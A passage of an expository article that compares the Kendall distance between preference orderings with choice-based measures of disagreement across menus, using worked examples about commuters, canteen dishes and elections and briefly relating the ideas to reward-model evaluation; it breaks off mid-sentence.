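# Distance between preference orderings and disagreement in actual choices

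## What are a preference ordering, a menu and the Kendall distance?

A preference ordering is a ranking of outcomes from best to worst. Economists, voting theorists and people who study AI systems often want to know how far apart two such rankings are. One way to measure this is to count the pairs of outcomes that the rankings put in opposite order. This count is called the Kendall distance, after the statistician Maurice Kendall. Another way is to take the sets of options that actually come up and ask how often the two rankings would lead to different picks. The Kendall distance is much easier to obtain because it requires no knowledge of which decisions will arise, but for the same reason it is not always a reliable guide to how often the picks will differ.

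### Orderings, menus and choice

An outcome is any item being ranked, such as a state of the world, an answer to a question or a policy. A strict ordering places one of any two different outcomes above the other, with no ties, and if x is above y and y is above z, then x is above z. Four outcomes have 24 possible strict orderings, and ten have more than three million.

Suppose Ana can get to work in four ways, and her preference ordering, from best to worst, is train, bicycle, bus, taxi. During a rail strike she can take only the bicycle, the bus or the taxi, and if she also has a flat tyre, only the bus or the taxi. A menu is the set of outcomes available in one decision. Nishimura and Ok (2022), in *A Class of Dissimilarity Semimetrics for Preference Relations*, count any set of at least two outcomes as a menu, and they take the choice from a menu to be its best element under the ordering.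 With n outcomes there are 2^n − n − 1 menus, so Ana has eleven, six with two outcomes, four with three and one with all four. Her ordering determines her choice from each of them. She takes the train if it is available, otherwise the bicycle, and otherwise the bus. She never takes the taxi, because every menu that contains it also contains something she prefers.

This idealisation assumes that the chooser makes no mistakes and that the ordering does not change with the menu. Real people break both assumptions, but the idealisation is useful because it means that any difference between two choosers' picks from the same menu must come from a difference between their orderings.

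A preference model is anything that yields a preference ordering, whether or not it is a person. Ana is one example, and a reward model is another. Developers who train an AI system to give better answers usually cannot have people judge every answer, so they train a second model to score them. Typically, annotators see two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one, and training adjusts the scores until the marked answer tends to score higher. A common version sets the probability that annotators prefer answer a to answer b at 1/(1 + e^−(r(a) − r(b))), where r is the score. Sorting the answers to a prompt by score gives a preference ordering.

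A third kind of preference model is a ranking that researchers fit to an AI system's answers. They ask the system many questions about which of two outcomes it prefers, then look for the single ranking that best reproduces its answers. The answers may be inconsistent in ways the ranking doesn't show. For example, the system may favour x over y, y over z and z over x, or change its answer when the wording changes. The ranking summarises answers to questions about pairs, so any claim about what the system would choose from a larger menu is an inference.

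In the last two cases, the ordering omits the size of the gaps between scores and records only which outcome ranks above which. This is enough to predict the pick from a menu, but not to tell how much is at stake when two picks differ.

### Counting discordant pairs

Ana's colleague Ben ranks the same four outcomes train, taxi, bus, bicycle. Four outcomes make six pairs:

| Pair | Ana prefers | Ben prefers | Discordant? |
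|---|---|---|---|
| train, bicycle | train | train | no |
| train, bus | train | train | no |
| train, taxi | train | train | no |
| bicycle, bus | bicycle | bus | yes |
| bicycle, taxi | bicycle | taxi | yes |
| bus, taxi | bus | taxi | yes |

The Kendall distance between two orderings is the number of discordant pairs, meaning pairs that the two orderings rank in opposite ways. Ana and Ben have three such pairs, so the distance between their orderings is 3. The distance is 0 when the orderings are identical and reaches its maximum, n(n − 1)/2, when one is the reverse of the other. This maximum is the total number of pairs among n outcomes. Dividing the distance by it gives the normalised distance, which runs from 0 to 1 whatever the number of outcomes. For Ana and Ben it is 3/6, or one half.

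Statisticians more often report a correlation coefficient, tau, which carries the same information on another scale. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics, under *Kendall coefficient of rank correlation*, defines it as τ = 2S/(n(n − 1)), where S = 2N − n(n − 1)/2 and N is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order. If there are no ties and K pairs are discordant, then N = n(n − 1)/2 − K, so τ = 1 − 4K/(n(n − 1)), which is one minus twice the normalised distance. Tau ranges from −1 for opposite orderings to 1 for identical ones. Ana and Ben, with half their pairs discordant, have a tau of 0.

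Kendall (1938), in *A new measure of rank correlation*, proposed the coefficient as an easily calculated measure of how two rankings of the same objects are related, and worked out the values it takes when a fixed ranking is compared with every possible ranking. Of the 24 possible orderings of four outcomes, one is at distance 0 from Ana's, three are at distance 1, five at distance 2, six at distance 3, five at distance 4, three at distance 5 and one at distance 6. Ben's ordering is one of the six at distance 3.

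People who evaluate reward models use the same count to calculate pairwise accuracy, which is the share of tested pairs that a reward model ranks in the same order as a reference, usually the judgement of human annotators. If the test draws its pairs uniformly from all the pairs and there are no ties, pairwise accuracy is one minus the normalised Kendall distance. If a reward model ordered four answers as Ben orders his transport, and the reference ordered them as Ana does, the model would score 50 per cent, the average score from random guessing. If a test instead always pairs a good answer with an obviously flawed one, the score may be far higher than it would be over all pairs.

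### The same number as a count of swaps

The Kendall distance between two orderings, defined as the number of discordant pairs, is also the minimum number of swaps of adjacent items needed to turn one ordering into the other.

Three exchanges are enough to turn Ana's ordering into Ben's. Ana's ordering is train, bicycle, bus, taxi. Exchanging the last two options gives train, bicycle, taxi, bus. Exchanging bicycle and taxi then gives train, taxi, bicycle, bus. Exchanging the last two again gives train, taxi, bus, bicycle, which is Ben's ordering.

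The smallest number of neighbour swaps that turns one ordering into another equals the number of discordant pairs. Farnoud, Milenkovic and Touri (2012) sketch the proof in *A Novel Distance-Based Approach to Constrained Rank Aggregation*. Swapping two neighbours changes only their order relative to each other, because every other outcome stays above both or below both. Each swap can therefore remove at most one discordant pair, so three discordant pairs need at least three swaps. More swaps are never needed. As long as the current ordering differs from the target, at least one pair of neighbours is in the wrong order, because if every neighbouring pair were in the right order, consistency would make the whole list correct. Swapping those two neighbours removes one discordant pair. Sorting programs that repeatedly swap neighbours rely on the same fact.

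### Why every swap weighs the same

The count treats all swaps alike, so exchanging first and second place adds one to the distance, just as exchanging the last two places does. The mathematician John Kemeny justified this equal treatment by listing conditions that a distance between rankings ought to meet and showing that only one distance meets them. According to Can and Storcken (2013) in *A re-characterization of the Kemeny distance*, he published the result in 1959, and the proof appeared in his 1962 book with J. Laurie Snell. Kemeny wanted the distance for combining votes, where the ranking with the smallest total distance to everybody's ballot can serve as the compromise.

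He requires the function to be a distance in the ordinary mathematical sense: it is never negative, it is zero only between identical orderings, it is the same in both directions, and the distance between two orderings is never greater than the total distance through a third. Under neutrality, renaming the outcomes must not change the distance, so no outcome has a special status. The smallest distance between two different orderings is one, which only fixes the unit. Under reducibility, outcomes that both orderings place identically at the top or at the bottom can be deleted without changing the distance.

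The remaining condition, betweenness, is the most important. One ordering lies between two others if it ranks every pair on which those two agree the same way they do. *Directional Revision under Two-Horizon Deliberation* (2026), a paper on revealed preference, still uses this definition. The condition requires that if R′ lies between R and R″, the distance from R to R″ equals the distance from R to R′ plus the distance from R′ to R″. The orderings on the path from Ana to Ben all lie between their two orderings, because each keeps the train on top, which is the only thing Ana and Ben agree about.

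Equal weights for all swaps follow from these conditions. Can and Storcken give the argument for any three consecutive outcomes, and Ana and Ben can illustrate it because Ben reverses Ana's last three. By neutrality, the weight of a swap at a given place in the ranking doesn't depend on which outcomes are swapped. Let p be the weight of swapping second and third place, and q the weight of swapping third and fourth. The path described above swaps third and fourth, then second and third, then third and fourth again, for a total of 2q + p. Another path swaps bicycle and bus at second and third place, then bicycle and taxi at third and fourth, then bus and taxi at second and third, for a total of 2p + q. Both paths run only through orderings that lie between Ana's and Ben's, so by betweenness each total must equal the distance from Ana to Ben. Hence 2q + p = 2p + q, and p = q. The same argument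 applies to first and second place against second and third, and so on down a list of any length. All swaps therefore have the same weight, which is one with a suitable choice of unit.

Surprisingly, this argument does not use reducibility, the condition that explicitly makes position in the ranking irrelevant. Farnoud and colleagues found that for strict orderings the other conditions already force equal weights, though they had hoped that removing reducibility would allow distances that weight the top of a ranking more heavily. They conjectured that the same holds for rankings with ties, which Kemeny had allowed, and Can and Storcken proved it.

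So anyone who thinks that a swap at the top should count for more has to give up neutrality or betweenness. Farnoud and colleagues think that for many purposes it should count for more. In their example, a list of the ten best cities to live in has Melbourne first, Vienna second, Toronto fourth and Calgary fifth. Swapping Toronto and Calgary changes the list by a distance of 1, and so does swapping Melbourne and Vienna, though readers notice the second change much sooner. They keep neutrality and weaken betweenness, which lets the weight of a swap depend on its position. Betweenness seems the right condition to question. It is geometrically appealing, but it requires every path through intermediate orderings to have the same length, and someone who cares more about the top of the list has no reason to accept that.

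In the version of the Kendall distance that allows ties, the smallest possible change is to make or break a tie between two outcomes, which counts as one. Fully reversing a pair then counts as two. Nishimura and Ok follow this convention, as does much of the economic literature, so their distance between two strict orderings is twice the number of discordant pairs.

### What the distance implies about choices

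Kemeny's conditions don't involve menus or choices, but the Kendall distance between two strict orderings equals the number of two-outcome menus on which they give different choices. If the distance is zero, the orderings have no discordant pair, so they are identical and give the same choice from every menu. If the distance is positive, there is at least one discordant pair, and the orderings give different choices from the menu containing just those two outcomes.

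The distance is much less informative about larger menus. Ana and Ben both take the train whenever it runs, so their choices differ only on the four menus without it. A third colleague, Carla, ranks the taxi first, then the train, the bicycle and the bus. She and Ana also have three discordant pairs, the taxi against each of the others, so Carla is exactly as far from Ana as Ben is, with the same tau of 0. But Carla takes the taxi whenever it is available and Ana never does when there is an alternative, so their choices differ on seven of the eleven menus. A distance of 3 is therefore compatible with different choices on four menus or on seven, although a distance of 0 does guarantee identical choices on every menu. These counts don't yet take into account how often each menu occurs, which depends in part on how often the trains run.

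## Can distant orderings choose alike and close ones choose differently?

Both can happen. If the trains always run, Ana and Ben never choose differently, even though they rank half of all pairs in opposite order. With more outcomes, the gap between how far apart two orderings are and how often they lead to different choices can be much wider.

### Ten dishes and three orderings

Suppose a canteen has a repertoire of ten dishes, numbered 1 to 10, and serves some of them each day. Compare three orderings of the dishes:

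| Ordering | From best to worst | Pairs discordant with P |
|---|---|---|
| P | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10 | none |
| Q | 1, 2, 3, 10, 9, 8, 7, 6, 5, 4 | 21 of 45 (47%) |
| R | 2, 1, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10 | 1 of 45 (2%) |

Q ranks the top three dishes in the same order as P but reverses the other seven, which changes the order of 21 pairs. R differs from P only in swapping the top two. Kendall's tau is 0.07 between P and Q, which is usually read as almost no relation, and 0.96 between P and R, which is usually read as almost complete agreement.

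Suppose the canteen serves dishes 1 and 2 every day and varies the rest. Someone with ordering P or Q then eats dish 1 every day, and someone with ordering R eats dish 2, so P always gives the same choice as Q and never the same choice as R. P and Q would still always give the same choice if every menu contained just one or more of dishes 1, 2 and 3.

The result is reversed in a canteen where the top three dishes are never available and at least two of the others always are. There, P and Q lead to different choices every day, while P and R always lead to the same choice. The Kendall distances are the same in both canteens because they depend only on the orderings.

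### Which pairs in a menu matter

Two orderings give identical choices on a collection of menus exactly when they have the same top outcome in every menu. This follows almost directly from the definition of choice. Kumar (2026), in *Identifiable Preference Types and Optimal Menu-Choice Experiments*, uses the condition to group together orderings that no one could distinguish by observing the choices.

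If both orderings choose x from a menu of k outcomes, both must rank x above each of the other k − 1. Since the menu contains k(k − 1)/2 pairs, they have to agree on a share of 2/k of them and may disagree on all the rest. When the canteen serves dishes 2, 5 and 8, for example, P and Q both rank dish 2 above the other two. They disagree about 5 and 8, but both still choose dish 2.

It follows that two orderings always lead to the same choices if no menu contains a discordant pair. If they led to different choices from some menu, x under the first ordering and y under the second, then the first would rank x above y and the second would rank y above x, making x and y a discordant pair in that menu. The condition is sufficient but, as dishes 5 and 8 show, not necessary.

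Baldiga and Green (2010), in *Choice-based Measures of Conflict in Preferences*, note that two people agree on the best choice if their preferences differ only about unavailable options, or about options that both rank below the ones they agree on. Checking only for discordant pairs within menus excludes differences about unavailable options, but it still counts differences about low-ranked ones, which don't affect the choice either.

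The Kendall distance between two orderings is the number of swaps of neighbours needed to turn one into the other. As Kumar explains, such a swap changes the choice from a menu only if the menu contains both neighbours and nothing ranked above them. Turning P into Q takes 21 swaps, all among dishes 4 to 10. If every menu includes dish 1, 2 or 3, none of these swaps changes any choice, though they all count towards the distance. Turning P into R takes one swap, of dishes 1 and 2. Nothing ranks above these dishes, so the swap changes the choice from every menu that contains both.

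Kumar proves that, in general, if two orderings give the same choices on a collection of menus, a series of neighbour swaps can turn one into the other without changing any of those choices at any step. Only the number of pairs available for swapping limits the length of the series.

Three outcomes x, y and z have six orderings. If the only menu contains all three, the orderings fall into three groups of two, according to which outcome is on top. The orderings x, y, z and x, z, y are in the same group, and they lead to different choices only when the menu contains just y and z. In an ordering of any length, the order of the last two outcomes affects the choice only from the menu that contains just those two.

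The same groups limit what a researcher can learn by rewarding people for honest answers. Azrieli, Chambers and Healy (2021), in *Constrained preference elicitation*, consider a researcher who wants to know only which group a person's ordering belongs to. When beliefs about the randomisation involved are subjective, the researcher can elicit the group if and only if each group is defined by what the person would choose from some list of menus.

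### How the size of the menu changes the comparison

Suppose next that every menu of k dishes is equally likely. P and Q give different choices only if all k dishes come from the bottom seven, which has probability C(7,k)/C(10,k), where C(n,k) is the number of ways to pick k items from n. P and R give different choices if the menu contains both dish 1 and dish 2. Dish 1 is on the menu with probability k/10, and if it is, dish 2 is there too with probability (k − 1)/9, so the probability of a different choice is k(k − 1)/90.

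| Dishes on the menu | Number of menus | P and Q differ | P and R differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 45 | 21 (47%) | 1 (2%) |
| 3 | 120 | 35 (29%) | 8 (7%) |
| 4 | 210 | 35 (17%) | 28 (13%) |
| 5 | 252 | 21 (8%) | 56 (22%) |
| 6 | 210 | 7 (3%) | 70 (33%) |
| 7 | 120 | 1 (1%) | 56 (47%) |
| 8 | 45 | 0 | 28 (62%) |
| 9 | 10 | 0 | 8 (80%) |
| 10 | 1 | 0 | 1 (100%) |
| All sizes | 1,013 | 120 (12%) | 256 (25%) |

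With two dishes on the menu, the percentages are the normalised Kendall distances. As menus get larger, Q differs from P less often, because the menu is more likely to include one of the three dishes that both place on top, while R differs from P more often, because the menu is more likely to include both of the dishes that P and R rank differently. On menus of five or more dishes, R differs from P more often than Q does, even though R is much closer to P by the Kendall distance.

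Over all 1,013 menus, R differs from P about twice as often as Q does, because most of the possible menus are fairly large. Q differs from P on 29 of the 638 menus with five or more dishes, and R on 219. On the 375 smaller menus, Q differs on 91 and R on 37. So if the canteen usually offers two or three dishes, the Kendall distance correctly identifies which ordering will more often lead to a different meal. Counting every menu once also treats all menus as equally likely, which would be true of few real canteens.

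### How far the two measures can come apart

The gap between distance and disagreement is widest when every outcome is always available. Only the top outcome then affects the choice, so two people with the same top outcome always choose alike, even if one ranks everything below it in the reverse order. With n outcomes, (n − 1)(n − 2)/2 of the n(n − 1)/2 pairs lie below the top, so the share of discordant pairs can be as high as (n − 2)/n. For ten outcomes this is 80 per cent, with a tau of −0.6. For a hundred it is 98 per cent, with a tau of −0.96, so the orderings are nearly opposite even though the choices are always the same.

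Conversely, close orderings can lead to different choices. Swapping the top two outcomes changes the choice every time, but among a hundred outcomes it makes only one of the 4,950 pairs discordant, or 0.02 per cent.

These extremes can also occur when some outcomes are unavailable. Suppose each menu has at least k of the n outcomes. Two orderings then always choose alike exactly when their first n − k + 1 places hold the same outcomes in the same order. This match is sufficient because only k − 1 outcomes remain below those places, too few to fill a menu, so every menu includes at least one outcome from the matching part. It is necessary because the choice from the full menu identifies the top outcome, the choice from the menu without that outcome identifies the next one, and so on until only k outcomes are left.

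In the canteen, if at least eight dishes are always available, the first three places must match for choices to be identical. The other seven dishes can come in any order, which gives 5,040 orderings, including P itself. Q is the farthest of these from P, so at most 47 per cent of pairs can be discordant when choices from menus of this size are identical.

The gap can also be large when all menus are equally likely. Suppose an ordering of a hundred outcomes is changed by keeping the top three in place and reversing the other 97. This makes 94 per cent of pairs discordant but changes the choice on only about one menu in eight, because the choice stays the same on any menu that contains one of the top three. Swapping just the top two outcomes changes the choice on about one menu in four, because those menus contain both.

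### Where the reversals occur

Nishimura and Ok begin their case for a distance based on choice by ranking five outcomes from x₁ (best) to x₅ (worst) and comparing the effect of swapping x₁ and x₂ with that of swapping x₄ and x₅. Each swap creates one discordant pair. There are 26 menus with at least two outcomes. Swapping x₁ and x₂ changes the choice from all eight menus that contain both, since each of the other three outcomes can be present or absent. Swapping x₄ and x₅ changes the choice only from the menu {x₄, x₅}. Nishimura and Ok conclude that how much two preferences differ in the choices they lead to depends on where the reversals are as well as how many there are.

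Replacing the Kendall distance with another distance that counts reversals may not help. Nishimura and Ok (2023) note in *Best Complete Approximations of Preference Relations* that several well-known distances of this kind also treat the two swaps in the example as equal.

Nishimura and Ok illustrate the same point with the 2020 US presidential election and four tickets: Trump and Pence, Biden and Harris, Hawkins and Walker, and Jorgensen and Cohen. They imagine four voters who all rank the first two tickets above the other two. Two voters disagree only about whether Trump or Biden is better. The other two both support Trump and disagree only about which minor ticket is better. The Kendall distance is the same within each pair, but the first pair vote for opposing tickets while the second pair both vote for Trump.

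This assumes that people vote for their favourite, though supporters of minor candidates often don't. It is still a good illustration because an election is a single menu known in advance. The order of the minor tickets would matter only if both major tickets withdrew, which is too unlikely to matter much when comparing these voters' likely ballots.

Like Farnoud and colleagues, Aveni, Crippa and Principi (2024) object to weighting all swaps equally. In *On the Weighted Top-Difference Distance*, they cite studies of click-through rates in web search, the share of users who click on a given result. These rates fall much more between the first and second results than between results further down, so swapping the top two results moves more traffic than a swap lower down. People may click on the first result partly because it is first, though, so the studies are better evidence about the effects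 of a swap than about what users prefer.

Another of Nishimura and Ok's examples concerns people who cannot rank some of the options. It uses two orderings of four outcomes that differ by swapping the second-best and the worst, as Ana's and Ben's do. Suppose that Dora, a fourth colleague, cannot rank any of the four ways of getting to work. Missing comparisons count much as ties do, so a reversed pair counts as two and a pair that only one person ranks counts as one. Ana and Ben have three reversed pairs, so the distance between them is 6. Ana ranks six pairs and Dora ranks none, so the distance between them is also 6.

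Ben's choices are closer to Ana's than Dora's are. He and Ana choose differently on only four menus. Dora finds every option on every menu acceptable, and Nishimura and Ok count this as different from Ana's single choice on all eleven menus. That seems a little harsh, because Ana's choice is always among those Dora would accept. If Dora picked at random, she would match Ana half the time on menus of two, a third of the time on menus of three and a quarter of the time on the menu of four. On average she would differ from Ana on about 6.4 of the eleven menus, still well above Ben's four.

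### How much a different choice costs

Someone comparing orderings may care about how bad the differing choices are as well as how often they occur. When R leads to a different choice from P, it picks the second-best available dish by P's ranking. When Q does, it picks the worst, because it reverses P's ranking of everything on the menu. An eater with ordering P who let someone else order lunch might well prefer a frequent small loss to a rare large one.

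A rough way to include this is to count how many places lower in P the other ordering's choice is, and add these counts over all 1,013 menus. R's choice is one place lower on each of 256 menus, for a total of 256. Q's choice is one to six places lower on each of 120 menus, for a total of 522. By this count Q is again farther from P than R is, although Q's choice differs from P's less than half as often as R's does.

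The count gives every place the same value, which an ordering alone doesn't justify. The gap between dishes 1 and 2 might be larger than all the gaps below it combined, and then R would be by far the worse ordering to follow. To find out, we would need scores for the dishes as well as their ranks.

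## How can disagreement be measured across menus?

The menus on which P, Q and R lead to different choices were easy to count because Q differs from P only below third place and R differs from P only in the first two places. Most orderings of ten dishes differ in less orderly ways, and checking all 1,013 menus one by one would be tedious. Economists have found ways to count these disagreements without listing the menus, and one of their methods also covers people who are indifferent between some outcomes or cannot compare them.

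### The probability of a different choice

Baldiga and Green start from a menu distribution, which gives the probability that each menu arises. They measure the conflict between two orderings by the choice disagreement, which is the total probability of the menus from which the orderings choose differently. In the canteen that serves dishes 1 and 2 every day, the choice disagreement is 1 between P and R and 0 between P and Q.

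With ten outcomes, a menu distribution consists of 1,013 probabilities, too many to estimate from a few weeks of lunches. Baldiga and Green mostly work with simpler distributions in which all menus of the same size are equally likely. Such a distribution is determined by the probability μ_k, for each size k, that the menu has k outcomes. Each of the C(n,k) menus of that size then has probability μ_k/C(n,k). This implies that every outcome is available equally often, which would be wrong for a commuter whose trains run daily and whose taxis rarely turn up. The calculation below therefore doesn't apply to that commuter, although the definition still does.

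### Sorting from the bottom up

Baldiga and Green turn one ordering into the other by swapping adjacent outcomes and track which menus each swap affects. A swap at place i exchanges the outcomes in places i − 1 and i. It changes the choice only from menus that contain both outcomes and none ranked above them. Each of the n − i outcomes ranked below them may be on the menu or not, so the swap affects 2^(n − i) menus, of which C(n − i, k − 2) have k outcomes.

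Adding up these numbers over a series of swaps gives the right total only if no menu changes twice, and this depends on the order of the swaps. Bubble sort, a standard sorting method, goes through a list from the top, swaps any neighbours that are in the wrong order, and repeats this until none are left. Reverse bubble sort does the same but starts each pass at the bottom. Both methods need three swaps to turn Ben's ordering (train, taxi, bus, bicycle) into Ana's (train, bicycle, bus, taxi):

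| Swap | Bubble sort gives | Menus that change | Reverse bubble sort gives | Menus that change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | train, bus, taxi, bicycle | {taxi, bus}, {taxi, bus, bicycle} | train, taxi, bicycle, bus | {bus, bicycle} |
| 2 | train, bus, bicycle, taxi | {taxi, bicycle} | train, bicycle, taxi, bus | {taxi, bicycle}, {taxi, bus, bicycle} |
| 3 | train, bicycle, bus, taxi | {bus, bicycle}, {taxi, bus, bicycle} | train, bicycle, bus, taxi | {taxi, bus} |

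Bubble sort makes five changes, although Ana and Ben choose differently on only four menus, because the choice from {taxi, bus, bicycle} changes twice, from taxi to bus and then from bus to bicycle. Reverse bubble sort changes it directly from taxi to bicycle.

Reverse bubble sort changes the choice from any menu at most once. Each pass moves up the list, comparing neighbours and putting the one that the target ordering ranks higher in the upper place. The outcome moving up is therefore the highest in the target ordering of all those the pass has reached so far. Suppose this outcome is on a menu and overtakes the current choice from that menu. The rest of the menu is further down the list, where the pass has already been, so the target ordering ranks this outcome above everything else on the menu. Nothing else on the menu will overtake it later, because the method only swaps neighbours that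 are in the wrong order.

Baldiga and Green call a series of swaps with this property a minimal path, or "lexicographically minimal" in the published version of their paper, *Assent-maximizing social choice* (2011). There may be several minimal paths between two orderings, but all have the same number of swaps at each place. Only a swap at place 2 can affect the full menu, only swaps at places 2 and 3 can affect menus with one outcome missing, and so on. The number of menus of each size that change therefore determines the number of swaps at each place, starting from the top.

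### From swaps to a probability

Let x_i be the number of swaps that reverse bubble sort makes at place i. For menus that depend only on size, the choice disagreement is

x_2·d_2 + x_3·d_3 + … + x_n·d_n,

where d_i is the probability that the menu is one of those affected by a swap at place i. To find d_i, multiply μ_k/C(n,k), the probability of a single menu of size k, by C(n − i, k − 2), the number of such menus that the swap affects, and add up the results for all sizes k from 2 to n.

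To turn Q into P, the first pass takes dish 4 from tenth place to fourth, with one swap at each of the places 10, 9, 8, 7, 6 and 5. The next pass takes dish 5 from tenth place to fifth, which needs one swap fewer, and the sixth pass makes only a single swap at place 10. Counting every menu once gives:

| Place of the swap | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of swaps | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 21 |
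| Menus affected by each | 32 | 16 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 | |
| Menus affected in all | 32 | 32 | 24 | 16 | 10 | 6 | 120 |

This agrees with the 120 menus found earlier. Ordinary bubble sort also makes 21 swaps, but six are at place 5 and only one is at place 10, so the same sum would be 321. On the menu containing only the seven lower dishes, bubble sort changes the choice six times.

### Pairs, all menus and the full menu

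The weights d_i take a simple form for three menu distributions:

| Menus that arise | Weight of a swap at place i | P and Q | P and R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only pairs, all equally likely | 2/(n(n − 1)) | 47% | 2% |
| All menus, equally likely | 2^(n − i)/(2^n − n − 1) | 12% | 25% |
| Only the full menu | 1 if i = 2, otherwise 0 | 0% | 100% |

When only pairs arise, every swap has the same weight and the choice disagreement is the normalised Kendall distance. When all menus are equally likely, each swap counts half as much as a swap one place higher. When every outcome is always available, only a swap at place 2 counts, and this happens at most once because the first pass puts the right outcome on top.

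Baldiga and Green use slightly different weights from those given here. They give pairs a weight of 1, which yields the number of discordant pairs rather than a probability. For all menus they use 1/2^i, which is correct if the empty set and sets with a single outcome also count as menus. Including those sets makes little difference with ten outcomes but halves every result with three.

Baldiga and Green devised the measure in order to combine the preferences of a group. They look for the ordering whose choice from a random menu is most likely to match that of a random member, which is the ordering with the smallest average distance from everyone. If only pairs arise, this is Kemeny's method. One of their examples is a textbook vote on the capital of Tennessee, in which people prefer cities close to home:

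| Share of voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 42% | Memphis, Nashville, Chattanooga, Knoxville |
| 26% | Nashville, Chattanooga, Knoxville, Memphis |
| 15% | Chattanooga, Knoxville, Nashville, Memphis |
| 17% | Knoxville, Chattanooga, Nashville, Memphis |

Nashville beats every other city in a two-way vote, so Kemeny's method puts it first and Memphis last. But when the menu has three or four cities, Memphis has the most supporters whenever it is available. If all eleven menus are equally likely, the ordering that best matches the voters starts with Memphis.

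The Memphis ordering matches a random voter's choice with a probability of 52.8 per cent. Baldiga and Green give 51.7 per cent for Kemeny's ordering, but adding up the voters on each menu gives 52.7 per cent. The margin is so small that a slightly higher probability of two-city menus would move the capital to Nashville, so anyone who uses the measure to settle such a question needs to know the menu distribution rather precisely.

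### When different orderings have a distance of zero

Choice disagreement is never negative and is the same in both directions. It also satisfies the triangle inequality, Kemeny's requirement about distances through a third ordering. If Ana and Carla choose differently from a menu, Ben can't agree with both of them, so that menu also counts towards the distance from Ana to Ben or from Ben to Carla.

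Mathematicians call such a distance a metric if it is zero only between identical orderings, and a semimetric if it may also be zero between different ones. Baldiga and Green prove that choice disagreement is a metric if menus of two have a positive probability, because any pair that two orderings rank differently could then be the whole menu. If menus of two never arise, two orderings that differ only in their last two places always lead to the same choice, so the distance between them is zero.

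The same reasoning applies to distributions that depend on more than menu size. Choice disagreement is then a metric exactly when every pair of options has some chance of being the whole menu. This condition is demanding, but predicting choices doesn't require distinguishing orderings that always lead to the same choices.

### Which distances have this form

Kemeny's betweenness condition requires all paths through intermediate orderings to have the same length. Baldiga and Green require this only of minimal paths. Between Ben and Ana, the minimal path has length d_3 + 2d_4, and bubble sort's path has length 2d_3 + d_4. Kemeny's condition makes these lengths equal, so d_3 = d_4. Under the weaker condition, the distance is d_3 + 2d_4 and the other path may be longer, so a swap at third place can count for more than a swap at fourth.

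Baldiga and Green add three conditions. The function must be at least a semimetric. Renaming the outcomes must not affect which of two orderings is closer to a third, and a swap near the top must count at least as much as one lower down. They prove that every distance meeting these conditions is a sum of the form x_2·d_2 + … + x_n·d_n, with weights that never increase from the top of the list to the bottom.

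They also claim the full converse, that every such distance is the choice disagreement for some menu distribution, but this is false. Take four outcomes and weights of 2, 2 and 1 for swaps at places 2, 3 and 4. The resulting distance meets all the conditions, including the triangle inequality. Let p_2, p_3 and p_4 be the weights needed on each menu of two, three and four outcomes. A swap at place 4 affects one menu of two, so p_2 = 1. A swap at place 3 affects one menu of two and one of three, so p_2 + p_3 = 2 and p_3 = 1. A swap at place 2 affects one menu of two, two of three and one of four, so p_2 + 2p_3 + p_4 = 2. This makes p_4 equal to −1, which is impossible because a menu can't have a negative probability.

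For four outcomes, the weights must also fall at least as much from place 2 to place 3 as from place 3 to place 4, and longer lists need more conditions of this kind. The theorem's conditions therefore allow some distances that correspond to no set of decisions. This doesn't affect the formula for choice disagreement, which doesn't depend on the converse.

### Ties and missing comparisons

Nishimura and Ok propose the top-difference distance, which applies even when some menus have no single best outcome. They treat the choice from a menu as the set of all acceptable outcomes, where an outcome is acceptable if the person strictly prefers nothing else on the menu to it. For each menu, they count the outcomes that are acceptable under only one of the two preferences, then add these counts over all menus.

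A preference in this sense can contain ties, leave some pairs unranked, and need not be transitive. Someone may prefer the train to the bus and the bus to the taxi but have no view on how the train compares with the taxi. Nishimura and Ok exclude only cycles of strict preference, because without a cycle every menu has at least one acceptable outcome.

With strict orderings, a menu adds 2 to the distance if the choices differ and 0 if they are the same, so the distance is twice the number of menus on which the choices differ. The distance is 240 between P and Q and 512 between P and R. Dividing the distance by twice the total number of menus gives Baldiga and Green's choice disagreement for equally likely menus. Nishimura and Ok do not cite Baldiga and Green and seem to have reached the same measure independently.

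The two approaches differ once there are ties or gaps. Ana is at a distance of 8 from Ben and 17 from Dora, who cannot rank any of the four ways of getting to work. On each menu of two, Dora accepts Ana's choice and one other outcome, which adds 1 to the distance, half as much as an outright disagreement. That seems fair, but each menu of three adds 2, the same as an outright disagreement, and the menu of four adds 3. The top-difference distance compares sets of acceptable outcomes, so a long list of acceptable outcomes makes it large even if the two people might well choose the same thing.

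Nishimura and Ok also allow each outcome to have its own weight. For example, an analyst of the 2020 presidential election might want disagreements about the two major tickets to count more. These weights apply only to outcomes, so every menu still enters the sum once.

### The axioms behind the top-difference distance

Nishimura and Ok show that the top-difference distance is the only semimetric that satisfies four axioms. One of them, additivity, is close to Baldiga and Green's condition on minimal paths. It concerns paths that add or delete one strict comparison at a time, and the order of the changes matters here too. Suppose Ana ranks only the train above the bus, and Ben ranks only the bicycle above the bus. From a menu of all three, both would accept the train or the bicycle but not the bus. Deleting Ana's comparison first would make the bus acceptable, although neither of them accepts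 it. Adding Ben's comparison before deleting Ana's avoids this detour. Nishimura and Ok prove that a path without detours exists between any two preferences with the same ties, and additivity requires distances to add up along it.

Another axiom says that only strict comparisons count. Someone who is indifferent between all outcomes is therefore at distance zero from someone who can't compare any of them, since both would accept anything, and so the distance is generally only a semimetric. It is a metric if all the preferences are complete rankings, with or without ties, or if they may leave some outcomes uncompared but have no ties. A further axiom fixes the unit: when a person prefers every other outcome to two particular ones, ranking one of those two above the other counts as 1, whichever two they are. Without this axiom, each outcome could have its own weight.

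Under the remaining axiom, adding or deleting "a over b" must change the distance in proportion to the number of menus on which this changes whether b is acceptable. Nishimura and Ok present this as a consistency requirement, which it is if all menus are equally important. Someone who thinks some menus matter more than others would have no reason to accept it. So the axioms clarify what the distance assumes, but they do not justify giving every menu the same weight.

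### Calculating the distance without listing menus

Thirty outcomes have more than a billion menus, so using the definition directly soon becomes impractical. Nishimura and Ok's formula takes one outcome at a time. An outcome x is acceptable to Ana whenever the menu contains x and nothing that she ranks above it. Let a be the number of other outcomes that Ana does not rank above x, b the same number for Ben, and c the number that neither of them ranks above x. Then x is acceptable to Ana on 2^a menus, to Ben on 2^b and to both on 2^c. It is acceptable to exactly one of them on

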